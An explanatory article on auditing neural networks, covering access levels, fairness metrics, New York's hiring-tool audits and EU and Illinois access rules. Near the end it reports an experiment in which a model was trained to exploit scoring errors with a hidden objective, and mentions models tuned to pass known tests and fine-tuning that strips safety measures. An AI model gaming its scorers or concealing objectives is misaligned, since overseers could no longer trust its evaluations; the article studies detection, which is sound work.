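# How auditors check neural networks against requirements, and what weight-space learning could add

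## What an audit of a neural network examines

An audit of a neural network checks whether a trained model meets stated requirements. The auditor is someone other than the model's builder, or at least a separate team within the same company. A neural network is a program that turns inputs into outputs through a long series of simple sums. The numbers in those sums, called weights, come from training on examples rather than from a programmer. A requirement may come from a law, a fairness policy or a hospital's treatment protocol. It often arrives after the model is already in use, when legislators pass new rules or researchers find new weaknesses (Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis, 2025, *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators*). Most audits test what the model does with chosen inputs, but some tools examine the weights directly.

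### Who audits, and how an audit differs from a benchmark

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) sorts auditors by who employs them. An internal auditor belongs to the organisation under audit. An external auditor is an independent party that the organisation hires. A third-party auditor has no such contract, and may be a regulator, a journalist or a non-profit. (Many writers call every outsider a third party.) Under New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since 2023, an employer may use an automated hiring tool only if an external auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor must calculate, among other figures, the rate at which the tool selects candidates of each sex and each racial or ethnic group. Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system either assesses its own product or goes to an outside assessor, depending on the case.

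Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that safety teams inside AI companies face pressure to narrow their checks or sign off early to meet a launch date. Outside auditors face less of that pressure but usually see only public information and public products. Some government bodies, including the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have had more access. These two tested models before release, and Brundage and colleagues report that developers fixed safety issues the tests found.

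A benchmark, by contrast, is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule. Developers use benchmarks to compare models, measure performance and track progress, according to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025). A benchmark score has no threshold that a model must stay above to satisfy a particular duty, and it may be unrelated to that duty. A hiring tool could rank first for accuracy and still reject women at twice the rate of men.

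Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, tried to measure the mismatch between what benchmarks test and the capabilities and tendencies listed in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. They had a language model sort 194,955 questions from six benchmarks into the Code's categories, after checking this method against human labels on a sample of 597. On average, 61.6% of the relevant questions concerned a tendency to make things up, and another 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, replicate itself or do AI research on its own. Developers also run tests outside this set. Two of the five developers in the study, for instance, had reported using SecureBio. Still, a high score on the popular tests is not evidence about the categories they leave out.

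COMPL-AI, a project by ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI, tries to connect benchmarks to the law. It derives eighteen technical requirements from the AI Act's principles and links twelve of them to public benchmarks. Its developers state that it is not official auditing software for legal compliance, as *VERA* (2026) notes. So a benchmark can provide evidence for an audit, but the audit also needs a requirement precise enough for the model to pass or fail.

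### A network with nine weights

A very small network is enough to show what there is to examine. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1. Two hidden units compute intermediate values, and an output unit adds them up:

h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)

h2 = max(0, x2 − x1)

y = h1 + h2

The expression max(0, …) keeps a number if it is positive and replaces it with zero otherwise. Two inputs give these results:

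| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The network computes the distance between its two inputs. Its weights are the multipliers in the sums, together with a constant, the bias, that each unit adds (zero throughout this network). Written out in full, the first unit is h1 = max(0, 1·x1 + (−1)·x2 + 0). The complete list is:

- into h1: 1, −1, bias 0
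- into h2: −1, 1, bias 0
- into y: 1, 1, bias 0

That makes nine numbers, all easy to choose by hand. In practice, training sets them: an algorithm runs the network on examples and repeatedly adjusts the weights until the outputs improve. Large language models have billions of weights, and training doesn't record why any of them has its value. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026), a paper about neural networks that steer farm machinery, states that no one can explain the value of a single number in a network trained this way. The claim is strong, but it describes the auditor's starting position fairly well.

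### Outputs, activations and weights

An auditor can look at a network's outputs, its weights, or its activations, which are the values it computes along the way. In the example, the first input produces the activations h1 = 0.5 and h2 = 0 and an output of 0.5. The activations change with the input, while the nine weights stay the same.

An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs, while one with white-box access can also see the weights and activations. Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to crash-testing it and also inspecting every component. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) also include gradients and permission to fine-tune the model in white-box access. Gradients measure how much an output would change if a particular weight or input changed slightly.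 They let an auditor search for harmful inputs systematically, whereas a black-box auditor has to rely on repeated queries. Fine-tuning means training the model a little further, which can bring out abilities that it does not normally show.

Grey-box access falls between black-box and white-box access. An auditor might, for example, see the probabilities a language model assigns to each possible next word. Casper and colleagues put training data, source code and documentation in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access. Brundage and colleagues, however, count training data as part of white-box access, so readers can't tell what an auditor's "white-box access" included unless the auditor lists it.

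Cen and Alur argue that an audit needs at least black-box access, meaning that auditors can give the model inputs and see its outputs. The same training data or network design can produce many different models, whereas the finished model's outputs are evidence about that specific model. A black-box test also still works if the design changes, because it depends only on the form of the inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues argue that such tests are not enough, because auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. The two positions are compatible, and Cen and Alur themselves acknowledge that black-box audits can miss problems.

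Testing the example network on sample inputs can miss a large error. Suppose someone adds a third hidden unit, h3 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1.95), and changes the output to y = h1 + h2 + 100·h3. The new unit stays at zero unless both inputs are close to 1, which is true of one in 800 of the possible input pairs. When it switches on, it can push y, which should never exceed 1, as high as 5. An auditor who tries a hundred random pairs has about an 88% chance of missing the unit altogether, but would see the 100 immediately in the list of what are now thirteen weights.

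### Why the weights fix the behaviour and still hide it

Reading the weights works so well there only because the list is short. In principle it should work for any network, because the weights and the architecture, the plan of which sums feed into which, together determine everything the network does. An auditor who knows the nine numbers and the architecture can calculate y for every pair of inputs, including pairs that no one will ever test. The auditor needs both, because without the max(0, …) step the same nine numbers would make the two differences cancel, and y would always be zero. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) accordingly defines a model as its trained parameters plus its architecture.

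A language model's output also depends in small ways on the software and hardware that run it. The weights produce probabilities for the next word, and the software often picks a word at random from those probabilities. The hardware adds a little noise. *DiFR* (2025), a study of how to verify that a provider runs the model it advertises, had to allow for harmless differences between runs of the same model with the same settings on different graphics processors.

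It is still hard to tell what the network does from its parameters. Someone given the parameters 1, −1, 0, −1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 would have to work through the sums to find that the network computes the distance between two inputs, and no one can do that by hand for billions of parameters.

The list is not unique. Swapping the two hidden units changes it to −1, 1, 0, 1, −1, 0, 1, 1, 0 but leaves the outputs exactly the same. A layer of ten hidden units has 3,628,800 possible orderings, all of which give the same outputs. Doubling the weights going into h1 and halving the weight coming out of it also changes the list but not the outputs. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Weight Space Learning*, write this equivalence as f(ρ(θ); x) = f(θ; x) for every input x, where θ is the weights, f is the function the network computes and ρ is the change to the weights.

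Changing a single weight can also change what the network computes. If the weight connecting h2 to the output changes from 1 to −1 and the other eight stay the same, the network computes x1 − x2, and its output for the second input in the table changes from 0.6 to −0.6. Any tool that reads weights therefore has to handle lists that look quite different but behave identically, as well as lists that differ in one place but disagree on half of all inputs.

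### What a deployed system adds

People who use an AI product rarely deal with the weights alone. Sun and colleagues define a system as a model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. A chatbot typically has instructions that the company places before each conversation, filters that block some requests or answers, and sometimes tools such as web search. The company may also store the weights at reduced precision, with fewer digits for each number, to save memory and time.

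This matters for an audit when, for example, a filter around the flawed network above cuts any y greater than 1 down to 1. The filter removes the worst outputs, but the weight of 100 still affects anyone who runs the model without it. Testing the system and reading the weights would then give different answers, and both would be correct. Casper and colleagues make the related complaint that a black-box auditor cannot study a filter separately from the model behind it.

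Courts and regulators have already had to distinguish a model from the system around it. In China, a court convicted the developers of the AlienChat app of producing obscene material. According to Sun and colleagues, the court blamed the system's makers because components around the model had led it to produce the material. Italy's data protection authority faced the reverse problem in 2023, when it blocked ChatGPT over the collection of personal data for training. OpenAI added disclosures and the service returned, but those changes could not remove data that the model might already have absorbed.

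Reducing the precision of a model's weights can change an audit's findings. *HindsightBench* (2026), a protocol for auditing whether language models let later knowledge leak into decisions set in the past, tested one set of weights at three levels of precision. One of its main measures held steady between the 8-bit reference version and a 4-bit version, but not in the 16-bit version, the most precise of the three. Lower precision therefore does not simply make a copy worse, and auditors have to record which version they tested. The model's settings also matter. Some statistical methods guarantee that a language model's set of candidate answers will contain the right one with a stated frequency. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) reports that for several models this guarantee weakened when, after calibration, the operator changed the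 temperature, a setting that controls how random the word choice is.

Outsiders often cannot tell which parts of a system they are testing. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's site for comparing language models, reports that the site's team could not verify whether an answer from a proprietary service came from the model alone or also from routing and tools. It also warns that some providers may serve lower-precision versions without saying so. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) notes that the same weights can behave differently on two dates if the operator has changed the surrounding controls, so a finding that "model X is biased" may really describe the service as it was that week. Brundage and colleagues expect some audit conclusions to go out of date within days or weeks for such reasons. An audit of the weights therefore covers only one component, though every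 product built on the model shares it.

### Learning from other networks' weights

Weight-space learning is machine learning whose input or output is the weights of other networks. A researcher collects many trained networks, treats each one's weights as a single data point, and trains a model to predict a property of a network from its weights or to produce new weights. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues propose a tool of this kind that edits a network to meet a requirement. They propose it for auditors as well as designers, provided the user has white-box access. Whether auditors should adopt such tools depends on what a full audit involves, which tools can already examine weights directly and how well, and what weight-space learning would have to develop before an auditor could rely on it.

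## Turning a requirement into a check that can pass or fail

An auditor starts from a sentence in a law, company policy or clinical protocol, which rarely specifies anything measurable. Before running a test, the auditor has to choose a quantity to measure, a limit for that quantity and the population of cases it applies to. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues write the quantity as a function r(G, θ, p), where G is the network's structure (its units and their connections) and θ is its weights. The distribution p describes how often the model will encounter each case and what the right answer is. The function returns one number, which is lower when the model is closer to meeting the requirement.

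An audit needs a pass mark for r, written τ (tau), which is the largest value the requirement allows. The check passes if r(G, θ, p) ≤ τ. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues don't need a pass mark because they use r as a target for editing networks, which a later section covers.

### Three requirements written as functions

Data minimisation, a principle in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and most other data protection laws, allows an organisation to store and process only the information that a task needs. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues measure it by r, the number of active inputs. They switch an input off by setting the weights on all its outgoing connections to zero. The small network from the previous section, which computes the distance between two numbers, has r = 2. A loan model that takes twelve facts about each applicant, with four of them switched off, has r = 8.

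An auditor can measure how much computation a network needs by counting its non-zero weights, r, since a connection with a weight of zero contributes nothing and software may be able to skip it. The distance network has nine weights, of which three are biases equal to zero, so r = 6. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues first describe this count as the number of non-zero values in θ, which includes biases, and later as the number of connections, which does not. Both definitions give 6 for the distance network, but for the flawed version with the extra hidden unit, the first gives 10 and the second gives 9. If the limit were 9, the flawed version would fail under the first definition and pass under the second.

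For non-discrimination they use a criterion called equalised odds. It compares two rates across groups of people. In a hiring or lending model, the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of qualified applicants whom the model approves, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unqualified applicants whom it approves. Equalised odds holds when both rates are identical in every group. Hardly any real model would manage that exactly, so Kalogeropoulos and colleagues measure the largest gap, the equalised odds difference:

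r = max over all pairs of groups i, j of { |TPR_i − TPR_j|, |FPR_i − FPR_j| }

If the model can give more than two answers, the maximum also runs over the answers.

All three functions keep the same value when someone reorders the hidden units, as they should. A rule such as "no weight may exceed 50" can give different results for networks that behave identically. It would catch the weight of 100 in the flawed network, where h3 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1.95) and the output adds 100·h3. But a developer could multiply h3's input weights and bias by ten and divide its output weight by ten, which changes the unit to max(0, 10·x1 + 10·x2 − 19.5) and its output weight to 10. The network would then pass the rule while producing the same outputs, including the error.

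### A gap of 0.15 and a limit of 0.10

Suppose an auditor tests a lending model on past applicants whose qualifications are known, with 100 qualified people in each of two groups.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants the model approves | 80 of 100 | 65 of 100 | 0.15 |
| Unqualified applicants the model approves | 10% | 6% | 0.04 |

The equalised odds difference is the larger gap, 0.15. If the lender's policy sets a limit of 0.10, the model appears to fail.

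The 200 qualified applicants are only a sample, though, and another sample would give a somewhat different gap. The standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary between samples, is

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 100 + 0.65 × 0.35 / 100) ≈ 0.062

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured gap, from about 0.03 to about 0.27. The limit of 0.10 lies inside this interval, so the true gap could be half the limit or twice it, and the auditor can't tell which from this sample.

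Chance alone can also produce a failing score. A model that approved exactly 72.5% of qualified applicants in both groups would still show a gap of more than 0.10 in roughly one sample out of ten. (If the measured rates stayed at 80% and 65%, it would take about 600 qualified applicants per group to put the whole interval above 0.10.)

Cen and Alur propose treating an audit as a hypothesis test, a statistical procedure that keeps a starting assumption unless the evidence against it is strong enough. They compare the starting assumption to a legal presumption, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to overturn it. If the law presumes that the lender complies, the auditor has to show that the gap is above 0.10. If the lender has to prove compliance, it must show that the gap is below 0.10. The sample of 200 people isn't enough to show either, so the model stays on the market under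 the first rule and off it under the second. A requirement should say who has the burden of proof, because otherwise a company that the law presumes compliant benefits from supplying as little data as possible.

### Which evidence settles which requirement

The three functions don't all need the same evidence. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues point out that the count of active inputs depends only on the model's structure, while the equalised odds difference depends on the model's outputs for a population of people. Other requirements cover every input a model could receive, or how the developer trained it.

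| What settles it | Example | Could the weights alone decide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | The model uses no more than eight inputs | Yes, together with the architecture |
| Outputs on typical cases | Error rates differ by no more than 0.10 between groups | No, the auditor also needs representative cases |
| Outputs on every possible input | A radiotherapy model never recommends a dose above the protocol's limit | Yes in principle, but the calculation may be too large |
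| Facts about training | The developer had permission to use the training data | No, the auditor needs records |

Structural requirements are the easiest to check, because an auditor who has the weights can count the inputs with non-zero weights. An input whose weights are all zero cannot affect the output, so an auditor can confirm that a model ignores someone's age if all the weights on age are zero. Non-zero weights on age don't prove that age changes any decision, because its effects may cancel later in the network.

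For a requirement about typical cases, the weights determine the output for each applicant but not who will apply. The flawed distance network goes wrong on one in 800 input pairs if all pairs are equally likely. If a customer uses it only on pairs where both numbers are above 0.98, it goes wrong every time. The weights θ are the same in both situations, and only the input distribution p differs. A tool that reads weights could therefore at best predict the equalised odds difference for a population like the one it learned from.

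To check a requirement about every possible input, an auditor needs to know which inputs are allowed, but not how often each occurs. One bad input refutes the requirement. To confirm it, the auditor must either test every allowed input or prove it from the weights. For example, the original distance network can be proved never to output more than 1, because two numbers between 0 and 1 cannot be further apart than that. The next sections discuss how well such proofs work for larger networks.

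Facts about training are the hardest to recover from a finished model. A training algorithm could arrive at the same nine weights for the distance network that a person picked by hand. A model sometimes carries traces of its training, for example when it repeats a private document word for word, but the absence of such traces doesn't show that the developer never used the document. Cen and Alur note that black-box tests can't establish what developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and the weights generally can't either.

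One law can combine several of these. National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describes an amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, effective January 2026, that sets rules for AI in employment. Employers must notify employees when they use AI, which an auditor would check in the employer's records. The amendment prohibits AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected class, which an auditor would check on the tool's outputs. It also prohibits using zip codes as a proxy for protected classes. An auditor can see from the inputs whether a tool receives a zip code, but has to look at outputs to decide whether the zip code works as a proxy. Removing the zip code may not be enough, because other inputs can also stand in for a protected characteristic. Legal 500's *State And Local Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI* (2026) lists graduation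 year, continuous employment and speech patterns in video interviews among them.

### What the function leaves out

Each of these translations leaves out part of the original requirement. Data minimisation limits data to what is *necessary*, but a count of inputs doesn't measure necessity. A model that gives everyone the same answer uses no inputs and so gets the best possible score. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues address this by pairing r with a second function that measures how much the edited model's outputs differ from the original's. An auditor would need a similar second check, such as a minimum accuracy. The count also treats all inputs alike, so a model that drops four harmless facts and keeps a medical history scores better than one that drops only the medical history. The principle also covers storage, so a lender can break it by storing dates of birth that its model never uses.

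Another problem is that "fairness" can refer to several different measures. Besides equalised odds, Kalogeropoulos and colleagues name demographic parity, equal opportunity and counterfactual fairness. Demographic parity requires equal approval rates across groups, whatever the applicants' qualifications. Equal opportunity requires only equal true positive rates. Counterfactual fairness requires that a person would have received the same decision if they had belonged to another group, which auditors can't determine from approval counts.

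These measures can contradict each other. Suppose a model approves 80% of qualified and 10% of unqualified applicants in both groups, so its equalised odds difference is zero. Group A has 100 qualified and 100 unqualified applicants, and group B has 50 qualified and 150 unqualified applicants.

- In group A the model approves 80 + 10 = 90 of 200, or 45%.
- In group B it approves 40 + 15 = 55 of 200, or 27.5%.

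The model is perfect on one measure and 17.5 percentage points off on the other. Better engineering can't fix this, because a group's approval rate is q·TPR + (1 − q)·FPR, where q is the share of its applicants who are qualified. If q differs between the groups but TPR and FPR are the same across groups, the approval rates can be equal only when TPR = FPR, meaning the model approves qualified and unqualified people equally often. Someone has to decide which measure the law means, which is a policy decision.

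Equalised odds also relies on accurate records of who was qualified. If those records come from managers who underrated one group, a model that copies the managers will score well.

Some legal tests depend on facts that aren't in the model or its cases. In December 2025 New York State amended its Human Rights Law to recognise claims of disparate impact, where a practice unintentionally harms one group more than another. According to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, an employer can defend such a practice by showing that it is job-related, that the business needs it and that no less discriminatory practice would serve. An auditor can't calculate what a job requires from the tool's outputs. The article also describes an April 2025 presidential order telling federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. The same gap in outcomes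 between groups can therefore carry different legal risks depending on who brings the case.

Legal requirements often don't include a number. Article 15 of the EU AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy. If one patient in a hundred has a disease, a screening model that calls everyone healthy is 99% accurate but misses every patient who is ill. So before an auditor can test for "appropriate" accuracy, someone has to decide which errors count, on which patients, and how many are too many. The Act also requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy in its instructions for use, and the auditor can check whether that figure is true. Whether the figure is high enough is a separate question, and an auditor who answers it alone is in effect setting the standard.

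### New York's bias audits

Audits under New York City's Local Law 144, the hiring law from the previous section, now show what a narrow metric can miss. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes the law as an effort to combat discrimination in hiring. The law's central metric is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, so the women's impact ratio is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8. US agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. This rule of thumb, known as the four-fifths rule, does not define illegal discrimination.

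Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio r but sets no threshold τ for it. The enforcing agency's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, 2023), states that the law requires no specific action whatever the result. An employer whose tool selects women at a third of the rate of men can satisfy the audit rule by publishing that figure, although it may still face a claim under anti-discrimination law.

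Many tools give each candidate a score instead of a decision. For these tools, the law's metric compares the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample, which can hide a large gap. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the twenty highest scorers, and 17 of them are men and 3 are women, the ratio of interview rates is 3/17, or about 0.18. Gerchick and colleagues call the median unrealistic because employers set their own cut-offs.

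Gerchick and colleagues, a team from the American Civil Liberties Union and several universities, collected the 116 audits they could find from July 2023 to November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one impact ratio fell below 0.8. But the reported ratios were unreliable because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. The team calculated the range of selection rates possible given the missing data. If *a* applicants are known to belong to a group, *s* of them advance, and *x* other applicants have no recorded group, the group's true selection rate lies between *s*/(*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*a* + *x*). Suppose 20 applicants of unknown sex are added to the example of 100 men and 100 women. The women's rate could then be anywhere from 40/120 to 60/120, and their impact ratio from 0.67 to 1.

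Under that worst-case assumption, 70% of the ratios in the study could have been below 0.8. The team acknowledges that the assumption is extreme, because it puts every unknown applicant in the same group. When they assumed that unknown applicants resembled the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. Under either assumption, a published ratio of 0.85 with many unknown applicants is weak evidence.

Employers also had leeway in choosing the data. The agency's guidance lets auditors use test data when there are too few real records, but sets no standard for that data. It also lets them leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the sample. Gerchick and colleagues found an audit whose candidate scores came from a random number generator, so its results contained no information about the tool. Auditors may also pool records from several employers, so a company's published audit can contain little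 or no information about its own hiring.

The metric also covers only a small part of the aim. *Null Compliance* (2024) calls the audits "disparate impact audits" because they measure one kind of bias, and only for race and gender. They don't cover age, disability or pregnancy. Many employers may not need an audit at all. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer who gives a score and an interview equal weight could reasonably decide that the law doesn't apply.

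In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The city's agency had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. DLA Piper reports that the Comptroller's staff looked at the same set and found at least 17 potential ones. These concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the public posting, according to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (They write for DCI Consulting Group, which carries out such audits itself.)

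The difference between 1 and 17 is partly the fault of the agency, not just the law's wording, because the agency had a formal workbook for these reviews and didn't use it. Auditors also had trouble calculating the impact ratio. The law compares each group with the most selected group, so the ratio can never exceed 1. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio above 1 in 54% of the audits, mostly because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. Since professional auditors disagreed even about how to calculate a ratio, a requirement like "appropriate accuracy" will need much more explanation.

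The agency denied that non-compliance was widespread but accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to investigate all the potential violations or to set up a process for finding others without waiting for complaints. Its general approach has since become more aggressive under a new commissioner, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). Stricter enforcement would make audits under Local Law 144 more complete, but they would still use the wrong cut-off, the median, and have no pass mark.

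### What an auditor can sign

People who read an audit mostly want to know whether the model is all right, and some auditors have told them it is. One auditor in Gerchick and colleagues' collection declared that tools had "passed", including some for which most applicants' demographic data was missing. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. They recommend that lawmakers publish rules for reaching a verdict, like those for financial audits.

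Until such rules exist, the wording should match the evidence. For a requirement about every possible input, sampling can support at most the statement "No failure found in these tests." An auditor who tried a hundred random pairs on the flawed distance network would probably find no failure and could truthfully sign that statement. The statement should list the tests and explain how the auditor chose them, because a reader can't otherwise judge how thorough they were.

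"Proved for this range" is a stronger verdict, but it covers only inputs inside the range. An auditor can give this verdict on the claim that the original distance network never returns more than 1 when both inputs are between 0 and 1. If a customer enters 3 and 0, the network returns 3, but the proof is still correct because the input 3 is outside the range. The auditor also has to check that real inputs stay within the range, which may depend on software outside the model.

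Auditors should rarely write "meets the requirement." They can write it when the limit is eight active inputs and they have counted eight. For error rates on typical cases, they could write it if the whole confidence interval lies below the limit, provided they also state the confidence level and describe the population. The lending model above neither qualifies nor clearly fails, so the auditor should report that the measured gap is 0.15, that the interval runs from 0.03 to 0.27, and that the sample is too small to tell whether the gap exceeds the limit of 0.10.

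For Local Law 144, an auditor could sign a statement that the required calculations are complete and correct. A statement that the model is "free of bias" would claim far more than the law's metric measures. Either statement applies to one set of weights, so the auditor also needs to know that the company uses those weights.

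## Obtaining the weights and confirming which model they belong to

Companies seldom publish the weights of their most valuable models, so an auditor who wants to read them usually has to get them from the company. A legal right to test a model doesn't always include a right to its weights. The auditor also needs evidence that the weights the company provides are the same ones it uses to answer customers.

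### What EU law allows

The EU AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, and for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and serve as the basis for other products. When a high-risk system needs an outside check, the provider applies to a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products.

The European Commission's *Annex VII* sets out the procedure as it stood before the Act's 2026 amendments. The notified body starts with the provider's technical documentation and, where its task requires, gets full access to the training, validation and testing data. It can ask the provider for more evidence or more tests, and it must run its own tests if the provider's don't satisfy it. It can get access to the trained model and its "relevant parameters" only if it needs them to assess the system, has exhausted all other reasonable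 means, and gives reasons for its request. Laws on trade secrets and intellectual property still apply.

This order works poorly when faults are rare. An assessor who tries a hundred random pairs on the flawed distance network will probably find no errors, and so will have no failed test to cite when arguing that testing was insufficient. The best remaining argument is the general one that testing a sample of inputs can't show that a requirement holds for every possible input.

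Many high-risk systems are never assessed by a notified body. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, providers of hiring and credit-scoring tools assess their own products. Outside assessment mainly applies to some biometric systems and to products that already need outside certification, such as many medical devices.

The requirements also do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved the deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, the amended *Article 113 entry into force and application* sets the date at 2 August 2028. A radiotherapy model would normally fall under this later date.

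The Commission has stronger powers over general-purpose models. Its AI Office may evaluate a model under *Article 92* if the information it has already requested doesn't settle whether the provider complies, or if it is investigating serious risks across the EU. The article mentions source code and APIs, the interfaces through which one program sends requests to another, but not weights.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, lists access to model weights, to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and to the system's internal state while it runs. Evaluators may inspect and modify that internal state. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do, so that the provider can't study the tests and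 then train its model to pass them. Access to the weights isn't automatic, because it has to suit the purpose of the evaluation. But unlike a notified body, the Commission doesn't have to exhaust every other method first.

The Commission may appoint outside experts to do this work. It must consider any contract they have had with an AI provider in at least the previous twelve months when judging their independence. Providers that refuse access risk a fine. Going by the dates in *Article 113* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the power to fine them has applied since 2 August 2026.

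The Omnibus, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also gave the AI Office new powers over finished systems. These powers cover most products whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, as well as AI in very large online platforms and search engines. The AI Office can order a company to give access to such a system and explain it, and can fine the company for each day it refuses to submit to an investigation. Its officials can enter business premises and copy "books, data and other records". That wording probably covers a file of weights, though the regulation doesn't mention weights. The right of entry applies only to premises in the EU, and many developers keep their models on servers elsewhere.

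### What US state law allows

Illinois is the first US state to require yearly independent audits of the largest AI developers. The governor signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audits begin a year later. The requirement applies to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

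An audit under the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* checks whether the developer complies with the law, including whether it follows its own published framework for managing catastrophic risks. *SB0315* gives the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for that task, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the access clause doesn't name weights. An auditor could ask for them if the framework made a claim that only the weights could confirm. Much of the work won't need them. For instance, the framework must cover how the developer protects unreleased weights from theft, and an auditor can check that protection without reading the weights.

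The developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. These rules suit paper documents, but to analyse billions of weights, the auditor would also need a powerful computer on site and permission to run software on it. The audit report must describe the auditor's methods and the kind of information reviewed, so readers of the published version should be able to tell whether the auditor saw the weights, unless the developer redacts that part.

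Cooley notes that the comparable laws in California and New York don't require independent audits. As introduced in 2025, a California bill, AB 1405, would set up a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Registration might help a company decide whom to trust with its weights, but that version of the bill gave auditors no right to see them.

### How much access an audit needs

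The case for black-box access as the minimum is partly practical. Cen and Alur point out that it doesn't require a company to reveal proprietary technology, and that it takes less time and money, so auditors can repeat their tests often. They can also run the tests before launch, on cases that haven't yet occurred. Any further access should depend on the requirement. Once an auditor has fixed the hypothesis and the acceptable error rates, they can use statistics to work out what evidence the test needs. An auditor of the lending model in the previous section could have settled the question with more applicants, but not with the weights.

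Casper and colleagues consider black-box access too weak and are more concerned with faults that ordinary cases don't reveal. A developer who knows the tests can adjust the model's answers to them and leave the underlying flaw in place. Black-box searches for harmful inputs are also slow. Some estimate gradients by changing the input slightly and watching the output. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so the simplest version of this method needs more than 150,000 queries to estimate one gradient. An auditor who has the weights can calculate the exact gradient in a single backward pass.

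Black-box testers often work around not having a model's weights by using the weights of another model. For several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, researchers developed the attack on an open model, whose weights they could download, and then tried it on the closed one.

Casper and colleagues also argue that white-box access can provide evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor worries that a chatbot tells conservative and liberal users what they want to hear. Testing can turn up examples of this, but finding none proves little. With access to the model's internal values (its activations), the auditor can train a classifier to predict the user's politics from them. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't tailoring its answers to the user's politics. This is stronger evidence than a set of test conversations with no tailoring, but a better classifier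 might still succeed. Success wouldn't prove much either, since a model can represent a user's politics without using that information in its answers.

An experiment at Anthropic gives some direct evidence. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to exploit known errors in the systems that score its answers. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing about this training. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the hidden objective. The fourth team could only query the model and didn't find it. The result supports Casper and colleagues, but only four teams took part, and the training data may have helped the successful teams as much as the weights did.

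Much of the disagreement about whether auditors need the weights disappears once the auditor states the requirement. An auditor can compare error rates between groups with only black-box access and a good sample. An auditor needs the weights to rule out a hidden trigger, and may fail even with them.

### Theft, secrecy and ways to limit them

A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Whoever copies the weights has the core of the product. A leak could also harm the public, because a thief could train the model to drop its safety measures and the developer would have no way to stop it. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which training on a small number of harmful examples removed nearly all of a language model's safety measures.

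Developers have also argued that auditors don't need access to a system's internals. While lobbying on a draft of the AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated and propose several ways for auditors to work with weights that stay on the developer's servers.

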